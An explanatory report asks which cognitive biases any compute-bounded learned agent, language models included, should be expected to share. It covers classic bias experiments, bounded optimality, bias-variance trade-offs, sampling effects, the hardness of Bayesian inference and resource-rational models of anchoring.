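# Which cognitive biases should any compute-bounded learned agent be expected to share?

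## What are cognitive biases, and what is a compute-bounded learned agent?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as the true value of a quantity, the laws of probability or the rules of consistent choice. Since about 1970 psychologists have catalogued dozens of such biases in people. Some may come from specifically human traits, such as our emotions or our need to protect our reputations. Others may arise because no mind has unlimited data, time, memory or precision, and a mind that economises on these may well make systematic errors. If so, the same errors should appear in any compute-bounded learned agent, meaning one that learned its behaviour from finite experience and has limited resources for working out an answer. Animals fit that description, and so do artificial neural networks, including language models.

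### Bias, noise and norms

Plenty of errors are not biases. Daniel Kahneman, one of the two psychologists most closely tied to the subject, put the difference briefly to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. Suppose a crate weighs 100 kilograms and two people each guess its weight four times. Anna says 109, 109, 111 and 111. Ben says 90, 90, 110 and 110. Anna's average error is 10 kilograms and her guesses scatter by only 1 kilogram around their own mean. Ben's average error is zero, and his guesses scatter by 10. A standard measure of total error, the mean squared error, adds up the two:

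mean squared error = bias² + noise²

That gives 10² + 1² = 101 for Anna and 0² + 10² = 100 for Ben, so by this measure they are almost equally bad. Averaging corrects Ben's errors, giving exactly 100, but Anna's guesses average 110 however many she makes. Bias also makes errors predictable. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a team at a shooting range whose shots all land off the bull's-eye in the same area, so anyone would bet on the next shot landing there too. A limit on computation could make an agent merely erratic, like Ben. This report asks whether such limits push different agents off target in the same direction, which is harder to establish.

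Anna's guesses are too high only because the crate weighs 100 kilograms, and many questions have no such true value to check answers against. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that the "correct" probability of an event is hard to define, since people who know different things may properly give it different probabilities. Probability theory mostly constrains how one person's probabilities fit together. For example, someone who thinks rain is more likely than snow tomorrow must think "no rain" is less likely than "no snow". A researcher can therefore show that a set of answers contains an error without knowing which answer is wrong. But every claim of bias also depends on a norm, which a critic may reject while accepting the data.

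### The classic experiments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the experiments that made cognitive biases famous. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports one on anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number considered beforehand. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so the two medians should have agreed, whatever the true share was. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

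An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, where the first few steps yield a smaller result, and gave a median estimate of 512.

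A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure option was chosen by 72 percent. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group took the sure option. The theory of choice allows either preference but requires that it not change with the wording.

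The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which violates perhaps the simplest law of probability. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

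An obvious objection is that people interpret "bank teller" in such a pair as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answers correct. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having 119 other subjects rate each statement's probability on a nine-point scale, a format that gives less reason for that interpretation. Of these subjects, 82 percent still committed the fallacy, almost the same rate as before. The rate was only 36 percent among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and did a rating version, so training can weaken the error, whatever its cause.

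The last classic bias is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. The best-known examples involve medical tests. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so only about 2 percent of those who test positive are ill. When researchers from Harvard and MIT put a question of this kind to 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston hospital, 47 got it wrong, according to WGBH's *Doctors muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015). The most common answer was 95 percent, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

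People still make this error. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 86 physicians and students, and between 65 and 93 percent answered wrongly, depending on the problem. They also cite an example from Germany's public health institute. For a rapid coronavirus test of fixed accuracy, a positive result is right 2.0 percent of the time when 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and 81.6 percent of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

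People sometimes give evidence too much weight, but the 1974 paper also reports conservatism, which means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants. When people see a few balls drawn from one of two urns and judge which urn it was, the odds they give are usually far less extreme than the correct odds. A theory of bias has to explain why people give evidence too much weight in some tasks and too little in others.

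Tversky and Kahneman argued that wishful thinking did not cause these results, because several of the errors persisted when subjects received rewards for correct answers. That removes one explanation that applies only to agents with hopes and fears. The subjects may still have lacked time or memory, or never learned the rule.

### Heuristics and bounded optimality

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. When people are asked how probable it is that Linda is a feminist bank teller, they judge how closely she resembles one. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to how people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which works well enough on most days but makes things seem too far away in haze. On this account, a bias is the error that results when a useful shortcut fails.

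Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation, or what the result will be. Prediction is even harder for a machine, because a list of heuristics based on observing people gives no reason to expect the same ones in something built differently.

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that a person with little time takes the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, a strategy he called satisficing. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. Simon's proposal describes how a limited agent might behave, but not where the agent should set the threshold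 for "good enough" or whether a quite different procedure would do better with the same effort.

Computer science supplied an exact standard. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, begin with the perfectly rational agent of economics, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). Working out that action takes time, and so outside trivial settings no such agent can exist. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the ideal move and lose on the clock. Their remedy is to rank whole programs instead of single actions. Let M be a machine and E the range of situations it will meet, and let V(l, M, E) be the average value that M achieves in those situations when it runs program l, with all delays counted. The bounded-optimal program is then

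l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that M can run

where "argmax" means whichever option makes the expression largest. Some program always meets this standard, by definition. Of all the programs that fit in a small computer's memory, at least one has the best expected score at tournament chess, even if nobody can say which.

In the simplest case, each second of delay reduces the value of a decision by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running. Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent with a stock of decision procedures should then run the one with the highest q − ct, where q is the average value of the procedure's decisions and t is its running time. Suppose a quick rule's decisions are worth 60 points on average and take one second, while a careful calculation's are worth 90 and take ten. If each second of delay subtracts 2 points, the careful calculation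 is better, 70 to 58. If each second subtracts 5 points, the quick rule is better, 55 to 40, and if its errors are systematically in one direction, the best available design has that bias.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. A mind is resource-rational if it makes the best possible trade-off between the quality of an answer and the cost of computing it:

h* = argmax { E[u(result) | h, s] − E[cost(h) | h, s] }, over every procedure h in H

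Here H is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, s is the situation and the person's existing beliefs, u is the utility of the resulting judgment or decision, and E is an average over what may happen. The cost is the value of what else the person could have done with the time and mental resources the procedure uses. The best procedure by this formula is the one with the greatest expected utility minus expected cost.

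This calculation can produce Simon's rule. Lieder and Griffiths cite work showing that satisficing with an adaptive threshold is the best strategy for certain problems in which getting information uses resources. Researchers can likewise derive a heuristic from a task and a list of the resources it takes, before they observe anyone's behaviour, rather than discovering the heuristic through its errors.

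The framework's weakness is that some of its assumptions are hard to check. A theorist states the problem, assumes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best procedure, compares it with data, and revises the assumptions where the two disagree. Nobody can directly measure the resources a mental operation uses in a human brain, so a theorist who keeps revising may find assumptions that make almost any bias look sensible. Lieder and Griffiths offer the framework as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. A fairer test is to apply the same derivation to agents whose limits an experimenter can measure or set.

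### What "learned" adds, and how language models learn

In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood and practice have mostly solved that equation in advance, so people rely on the resulting habits instead of solving it for each decision. The extreme form of this is amortized inference, in which an agent answers using a trained mapping from questions to answers, with no new calculation for each case. The learner does the calculation once, during training, and each later answer takes little compute. The coronavirus example shows the risk. An agent trained only in places where a tenth of the population was infected would learn to answer "about 82 percent" to a positive test. If it gave the same answer in a place with 5 infections per 10,000 people, its estimate would always be too high, by a factor of forty.

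Training may not find the best procedure, either. Das, a computer scientist, pointed out that bounded optimality depends on which problems the designer expects the agent to face, and that finding the optimal design is usually too hard to compute. A bias in a trained agent may therefore result from a good trade-off between accuracy and compute, or only from training that failed to find one.

A language model is a learned agent in this sense. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good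 answers and rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer and for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Recent models have also learned to write out their working, in what are called reasoning tokens, before the final answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more calculation on a hard question mainly by writing more before answering.

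Now suppose that such a model reads the number 65 and then gives a higher estimate of the share of United Nations members that are African than it gives after reading 10. The cause might be a limit that all learners share, if any agent that has to stop computing early ends up too close to its starting point. It might be the model's architecture, in which every number in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, feeds into the calculation of the answer. It could also be the training goals, since raters may have preferred answers close to a figure the user mentioned. Or the model may be imitating people, since its training text contains many human estimates already biased by anchors, along with many retellings of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A single anchored answer doesn't reveal which of these four causes produced it, and they can act together. Comparing different agents helps to separate them.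 A shared limit should also affect a pigeon, or a network never trained on human text, where imitation of that text can't be the cause.

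## Must limited data and limited computation cause systematic errors?

*What Makes Us Smart*, by the cognitive scientist Gershman (2021), makes the broadest argument that limited data and limited computation must cause systematic errors. Gershman argues that any system that draws conclusions from limited data needs an inductive bias, a constraint on its hypotheses before it sees the data. Any system with limited resources also has to approximate, which causes errors he calls approximation bias. Gershman concludes that human errors are inevitable in a brain that works efficiently under these limits, and that intelligent systems designed for the same limits will make characteristically human errors.

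An inductive bias is a preference for some hypotheses over others, and it does no harm when the preferred hypothesis is true. To show that a learner has a cognitive bias, we must therefore also show that its preferences and shortcuts make it wrong in a consistent way.

*Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity* (Rich and Gureckis, 2019) names three causes of bias that people share with machine learning systems: small and incomplete datasets, learning from the results of one's own decisions, and biased processes of inference and evaluation. Simple mathematical models of scarce data, self-chosen data and limited computation show which errors result and under what conditions.

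### Limited data

Suppose a learner sees ten points on a graph and has to predict the height of an eleventh. Infinitely many curves pass through the ten points and give different heights for the eleventh, so the data alone cannot determine the prediction. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths compares three learners that differ only in the curves they consider. One fits straight lines, another quadratic curves, which have a single bend, and the third eighth-degree polynomials, which can bend many times. The points came from a quadratic curve with random noise added. The eighth-degree learner matched the ten points almost perfectly, but the quadratic learner would predict new points better because the eighth-degree learner had fitted the noise as well as the curve.

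Griffiths then gave each learner 100 fresh sets of ten points. The straight-line learner's answers were similar each time, but their average was well off the true curve. The eighth-degree learner's answers averaged out close to the true curve but varied wildly from one set to the next. The formula for Anna's and Ben's errors applies here too, with one more term:

expected squared error = noise in the data + bias² + variance

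Variance replaces noise² and measures how much the learner's predictions change from one dataset to another. The new first term is the part of the error that no learner can avoid.

Considering more hypotheses tends to lower bias and raise variance, which is called the bias-variance trade-off. When Griffiths supplied 100 points per set instead of ten, the eighth-degree learner's variance fell to about that of the quadratic learner. The straight-line learner would stay biased with any number of points, because a straight line can't match a curve.

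The trade-off explains why a learner with little data often does better with a narrow set of hypotheses. It doesn't prove that every such learner is biased. The quadratic learner had both low bias and low variance because its assumptions happened to fit the world. A narrow set of hypotheses also doesn't determine the direction of the errors. If the true curve is U-shaped, the best straight line is too high in the middle and too low at the ends. If the true curve is an upside-down U, the errors reverse, even though the same learner is still fitting a straight line.

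A learner can also favour some answers without ruling any out. Suppose the crates in a warehouse weigh 100 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a cheap scale makes random errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. (Assume that both follow the normal bell curve.) The scale reads 120 for one crate. Very heavy crates are rare, so a reading this high usually comes from a fairly heavy crate and an upward error. The best estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the warehouse mean:

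estimate = w × 120 + (1 − w) × 100, where w = 10² / (10² + 10²) = ½

This gives 110. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean shrinkage. Here it reduces the mean squared error from 100, for someone who always reports the reading, to 50.

Yet shrinkage is biased for every crate that is not exactly average. If many people each weigh a 120-kilogram crate once, their readings will average 120 kilograms but their estimates will average only 110. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 25, for a mean squared error of 125, compared with 100 for the raw reading. For a crate of exactly 100 kilograms, shrinkage's error is only 25. Shrinkage does better than the raw reading for any crate within about 17 kilograms of the mean, which includes 92 percent of them.

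Whether this is a cognitive bias depends on the standard used to judge the estimates. People who shrink their estimates toward the average underestimate the true weight of heavy crates and overestimate that of light ones. They make no mistake by the standard of probability theory, because crates that read 120 kilograms weigh 110 on average. If a psychologist tested people only on crates that truly weighed 120 kilograms, without telling them so, they would consistently guess too low even though they were making the best possible use of what they knew.

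### Choosing on noisy estimates

Someone who reports the raw reading avoids that bias but runs into another when choosing between options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and pick the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. Imagine that ten equally good candidates apply for a job and take a test whose errors average zero. The top scorer is the one with the luckiest error. The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the employer will overrate the winner by that much on average. The figure is 0.85 with three candidates and about 2.04 with thirty.

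The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because people then often choose the best one on its merits. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixed a simulation error that had made this reduction look larger than it is. Suppose three options have true values one noise standard deviation apart. People will choose the best option 73 percent of the time and overrate their choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 originally reported. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, they will choose the best option 98 percent of the time and overrate their choice by only 0.07.

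Shrinking the estimates before using them removes the disappointment. If a buyer picks the crate with the highest reading out of ten from the warehouse, its reading will be 121.8 kilograms on average and its true weight 110.9. Shrinkage turns a reading of 121.8 into an estimate of 110.9, which matches the average true weight.

So raw readings are right on average for crates of any given weight, but too high for crates that look heavy. Shrunk estimates are right on average for crates with any given reading, but too low for crates that are heavy. A short proof shows that no method avoids both errors. Let T be the true value and G the agent's guess, and take averages over all the cases the agent meets. If the guesses are right on average for every true value, then the average of G × T equals the average of T². If the true values also match the guess on average, for every guess, then the average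 of G × T equals the average of G² too. It follows that

average of (G − T)² = average of G² − 2 × average of (G × T) + average of T² = 0

which means that the agent never makes any error at all. Any agent whose data leave it with some error must therefore be systematically wrong in at least one of these two ways, whether it is a person, a pigeon or a neural network.

This result guarantees bias but doesn't determine its direction. With the same scale and the same crates, an agent that trusts its readings overestimates the crates that look heavy. This is a form of base-rate neglect, because the agent ignores how rare heavy crates are. An agent that shrinks its readings toward the average instead underestimates the crates that really are heavy, and an observer who knew the true weights might call it conservative.

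### Learning only from what one chooses

Unlike the warehouse agents, an agent that learns by trying things has control over its data, because each choice also determines what it finds out next. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, study a consequence they call the hot stove effect. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either.

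Suppose an option pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, so that it is worth 0.5 on average. A learner tries it once and gives up if the payoff is 0. If the payoff is 1, the learner tries once more and then takes the average. Half of all such learners quit with an estimate of 0. A quarter get a 1 and then a 0, and estimate 0.5. The remaining quarter get two 1s and estimate 1. The average final estimate is

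½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375

Every learner has averaged its payoffs correctly, but on average they undervalue the option by a quarter. Learners who were lucky at first collect more evidence, which tends to correct their estimates, while the unlucky ones collect no more, so their low estimates are never corrected.

The learner's estimate can be biased even if it doesn't quit sampling altogether. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the estimate is too low on average whenever a better start leads to a larger further sample. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Across learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up below zero. Bad luck counts for more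 because the first two payoffs are two of the three that the learner averages after a bad start, but only two of twelve after a good one.

In this example the bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs. Options with variable payoffs therefore seem worse than they are, and a learner may avoid them even if it doesn't dislike risk. Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to the usual view that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their traits. The same mechanism may explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who distrusts a stranger rarely finds out that the stranger was honest.

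But the direction of the error again depends on the procedure. Denrell also proves that the average estimate is too high when a worse start leads to a larger further sample. If the learner in the 0-or-1 example stops after a first 1 and tries again after a first 0, its average estimate becomes 0.625. A patient samples this way when they accept a reassuring test result but ask to repeat a worrying one.

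Denrell finds that a learner that uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, escapes the effect only in part, even though it takes account of how small its sample is. Such learners' estimates are unbiased when averaged over all the options they might face, but a count of the learners shows that most are too pessimistic. In a simulation with noisy payoffs, 57.7 percent of them concluded that their option was worth less than the average option, although they all knew that only half of options are. The average is still unbiased because the optimists, though fewer, have larger samples and so hold more extreme beliefs.

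The hot stove effect is less general than the result about guesses and true values. It requires an agent whose earlier results influence what it samples, and it fades as the samples grow. A neural network trained on a fixed collection of text does not choose its data, but one that learns from the results of its own attempts may, and can then show the effect.

### Limited computation

An agent could have all the relevant data and still lack the time to work out what they imply. Computer scientists study this problem using Bayesian networks, a standard way of storing knowledge about uncertain things. A network has variables, links showing which variables directly influence which others, and a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, flu makes fever more likely, and fever makes absence from work more likely. Together, the tables determine the answer to any question about the variables,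 such as how probable it is that an absent colleague has flu. The obvious way to find the answer is to add up the probabilities of every combination that fits. But 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, and each additional variable doubles the number.

Cleverer methods exist, but none is known to be fast on every network, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, a result that Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A fast method for exact inference would therefore give a fast method for a very large class of other problems, including logic puzzles for which decades of effort have not produced one. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the whole class, but nobody has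 proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Some logic puzzles can be solved by computing a probability. Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a long list of conditions, such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "don't invite both Bob and Carl". The host wants to know whether any of the more than 10³⁰ possible guest lists meets every condition. We can build a network in which a fair coin decides whether to invite each guest, and add a variable that is true if the resulting list meets all the conditions. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when a suitable list exists, so anyone who can compute it can solve the puzzle.

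An agent might settle for an approximate answer. For questions without evidence, it can often do this well by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. With 400 simulations, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points, however large the network is. Evidence makes the question harder, because the agent has to discard every simulation that doesn't match it. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the agent would need about a million simulations to get one it could use.

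Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in general, unless P = NP. As Kwisthout states the result in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, no fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5, even if there is only one piece of evidence and no variable has more than three direct influences. An agent that answers "50 percent" to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5, so under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee a better margin than that agent's for every network.

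The guest list shows how this can happen. Suppose we add 110 more fair coins to the network, and the agent learns that either the random guest list met every condition or all 110 coins came up heads. If no suitable list exists, the probability that the list met the conditions is 0. If even one exists, that list is over a thousand times more likely to have come up than 110 heads, so the probability is above 0.999. Even a very rough estimate of this probability would therefore be enough to settle whether a suitable list exists.

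Some of these errors must be systematic. The hardness result also covers fast methods that use randomness, given a closely related conjecture. If such a method's answers were always scattered around the right probability, as Ben's guesses were around the weight of the crate, the agent could run the method many times and take the average. This would still be fast and would give an accurate answer, which the hardness result rules out. So for some questions the average answer must be wrong, as Anna's was.

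The theorem concerns only the worst case over all possible networks and how running time grows with their size, so it implies nothing about any particular small problem. Exact inference is fast on many networks, such as those whose links form something close to a simple branching tree and whose variables each have few possible values. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) traces the hardness to networks with probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. It gives a fast approximate method for networks without such probabilities, provided there are only a few pieces of evidence.

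Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating Bayesian inference is often just as hard as doing it exactly. This challenges a common assumption in psychology, that the brain makes inference manageable by approximating it. They add that the fast algorithms researchers use perform well only on some kinds of problem. Whether inference is manageable therefore depends on the structure of the problems the agent actually meets. An agent that meets only easy networks may have no need to make these errors.

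An agent's probabilities are coherent if they fit together. Coherence alone takes little computation, since an agent that was certain of one complete description of the world, however absurd, could answer every question instantly without contradicting itself. It is harder to be coherent while also respecting the probabilities one already accepts. The host in the example accepts that each coin is fair and accepts the conditions, and these together fix the probability that a suitable list comes up. If P ≠ NP, no fast agent can always find that probability. On some questions, then, a fast agent must either give an answer that conflicts with its other beliefs or give up some of those beliefs. This limit does not excuse people who judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because comparing those two probabilities takes almost no computation.

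### Why the direction remains open

These arguments support a weaker conclusion than Gershman's. Any agent with imperfect data will make some systematic errors, and so will any fast agent that has to deal with every kind of network. But the arguments don't show that these errors will be characteristically human. Two fast agents can make opposite errors on a question too hard for them to work out. One stays close to 50 percent when it is unsure, and so changes its beliefs too little. The other looks for a single story that fits the evidence and answers as if that story were certain, so it often changes its beliefs too much.

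A theorist can predict the direction of the errors once they specify the agent's procedure and its environment. An agent that takes noisy estimates at face value will overrate what it chooses, and one that samples less after bad results will tend to underrate what it has tried. Deriving anchoring requires an assumption about how the agent computes as well as a limit on computation. The theorist might assume, for instance, that the agent starts from a number it has just considered and adjusts its estimate step by step until it runs out of time. For a trained agent, the training problems also matter, and they can determine whether a small network neglects base rates or relies on them too much. The amount of each resource matters too, since a machine may have far more data than a person gets in a lifetime.

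## Why would stopping early cause anchoring and overweighting of extreme events?

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from a number and adjust away from it, but usually not far enough. Their explanation leaves open why people stop too soon and how close to the anchor they should end up. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2017) derives answers to both questions from a limit on time.

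### A guess that improves in steps

The agent in this model assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity. Suppose its belief about the percentage of United Nations members that are African is a bell curve centred on 30, with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that could evaluate the whole curve would report the middle. The model assumes that the agent can only compare the plausibility of two values at a time. This is much easier than working out the exact probability of one value, which requires adding up the plausibility of all the alternatives.

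The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method, needs only the relative plausibility of two values. The agent starts at the anchor, say 50 percent, and considers a small random change, with increases and decreases equally likely. If the new value is more plausible, the agent moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new value's plausibility divided by the old one's. From 50, it always accepts a move to 45, which is 2.4 times as plausible. It accepts a move to 55 only about a third of the time, because 55 is about a third as plausible.

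After enough steps, the anchor no longer matters. The agent's estimate is then a random draw from its belief, so it is noisy but right on average if the belief is. Until then, the average estimate tends to lie between the anchor and the centre of the belief. A theorem about the algorithm puts a ceiling on the remaining bias, and the ceiling falls by a constant factor r, between 0 and 1, at every step:

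bias after t steps ≤ (distance from the anchor to the centre) × rᵗ

If the bias is as large as the ceiling allows, which is an extra assumption, then

average estimate = rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × centre

This is a weighted average, like the best estimate of a crate's weight from a noisy scale, with the anchor in place of the average weight of crates in the warehouse. Unlike that average, though, the anchor may carry no information about the quantity being estimated.

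### When to stop

Each step takes time, so the best number of steps is the one that minimises

expected error + γt

where γ is the cost of the time that one step takes. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the remaining error after t steps is 5 × 0.8ᵗ and each step costs 0.1. The first step removes 1 unit of error, which is ten times its cost. The eleventh removes 0.107, which is barely worth it, and the twelfth would remove only 0.086. The agent should therefore stop after 11 steps, with an error of 0.43 remaining. Going on for 28 steps would bring the error below 0.01, but the total cost would rise from 1.53 to 2.81. If each step costs 0.2 instead, the agent should stop after 8 steps, with an error of 0.84. (In the full model the error never falls to zero, because the agent is uncertain about the answer, but a constant amount of unavoidable error doesn't change the best stopping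 point.)

In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) ran an early version of the model and found that about ten steps or fewer were best over a wide range of penalties for time. Statisticians who use the same algorithm often run it for thousands of steps and throw away the early values, called the burn-in, because those values still depend on the starting point. An agent that is short of time does better to answer during the burn-in, even though its answer will be biased toward the starting point.

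The amount of bias also depends on whether the agent can adapt its stopping point to each problem. In the example with a step cost of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so another step is worthwhile only while that error is above 0.5. An agent that knew its remaining error would take 14 steps from an anchor 10 units away and 17 from one 20 units away, ending with an error of about 0.45 both times. More generally, Lieder and colleagues show that if the ceiling is exact, the leftover bias is at most c/log(1/r) at any anchor distance, where c is the cost of a step.

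An agent can't know its remaining error without already knowing the answer, so in the 2017 version it sets the number of steps in advance, choosing the number that works best on average for problems of that kind. If it always takes 11 steps, an anchor 10 units from the correct answer leaves an error of 0.86 and one 20 units away leaves 1.72, so the bias grows in proportion to the distance.

People's estimates partly follow this pattern. Lieder describes an experiment by Russo and Schoemaker in which the experimenter took the last three digits of each business student's phone number and added 400. The students said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after the resulting year, which served as the anchor, and then estimated the year of his defeat. Average estimates rose linearly with the anchor, although the correct answer was 451. But Chapman and Johnson found that making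 an already unrealistic anchor more extreme had less effect. People may therefore adapt somewhat to the problem, or discount a starting point that looks absurd.

### Does anchoring depend on what time and errors cost?

If people stop early to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them less biased. But payment did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. In later experiments, it did reduce anchoring when people came up with the anchor themselves, such as 100°C when estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest.

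Lieder attributes the difference to how much people know. Someone with only a vague idea of the answer finds neighbouring values almost equally plausible, and so accepts steps in the wrong direction nearly as often as steps in the right one, which means that extra steps achieve little. In a simulation based on people's measured uncertainty, the extra steps prompted by payment moved estimates from 66 to 78 percent of the way from a self-generated anchor to the right answer. With supplied anchors, the same number of extra steps left estimates at about 44 percent of the way.

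The model also came close to the average size of the bias in a well-known set of 15 questions with supplied anchors. The gap between estimates made from the low and high anchors was 48 percent of the gap between the anchors themselves for people, and 53 percent for the model. But the researchers chose the model's step size and time penalty to fit these data, and the values they needed vary widely across experiments, from 5 steps to 1,000. One reason is that a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones. Two fits to an experiment in which some people had to remember eight letters while estimating also disagree. The 2012 paper found that the memory task multiplied the penalty for each step by 1.7, while the 2017 paper's figures imply a factor of about 1,500. Both fits give a higher penalty for adjustment when people are mentally busy, but they don't establish how much higher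 it is.

A better test sets the penalties for time and error directly. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) did this in an online experiment about buses. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days, then predicted when a passenger who had reached the stop at a given time would depart. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. The time penalty was 30 points per second, and the error penalty was 10 points per unit of error. Every participant made 20 predictions with neither penalty, 20 with each penalty alone, and 20 with both.

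The first experiment supplied no anchor, and the researchers inferred each person's starting guess from the pattern of their errors. In the second, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or whose data were incomplete, leaving 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. The table shows how far participants moved from the inferred starting guess, as a percentage of the distance to the true departure time.

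| Cost of time | Cost of error | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was, as the model predicts.

The partial adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters drew each true departure time at random, so nobody could have known it exactly. Even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too high for short delays and too low for long ones, just as the best estimates of crate weights are too low for heavy crates. But a perfect forecaster would not have changed its predictions when slow answers were penalized more heavily. People did change theirs, which supports the model, although almost any theory in which people make less effort when effort is penalized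 more would also predict this. Lieder and colleagues add that two levels of each penalty can't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

The supplied anchors also had less influence than expected under the model. In the scenario quoted in the paper, the two buses leave 20 minutes apart. The low anchor was three minutes after the first bus, and the high anchor was three minutes after the second. If people had started at the anchor and covered 30 percent of the distance to the truth, their average predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. The actual averages were 10.0 and 12.1 minutes, about two minutes apart. Most people must have started somewhere else or largely ignored the anchor.

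### Rival explanations of anchoring

Another theory, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to the facts people recall. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, a person calls to mind facts that would fit a high share, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate, and they pull it upwards. The theory predicts that an anchor will work only if it brings relevant facts to mind, and that extra time will help little if the person keeps drawing on the same one-sided set. Strack and Mussweiler, who proposed the theory, found that an anchor influenced estimates only when it was related in meaning to the quantity. If people started from whatever number was in their heads, an unrelated number should have worked too.

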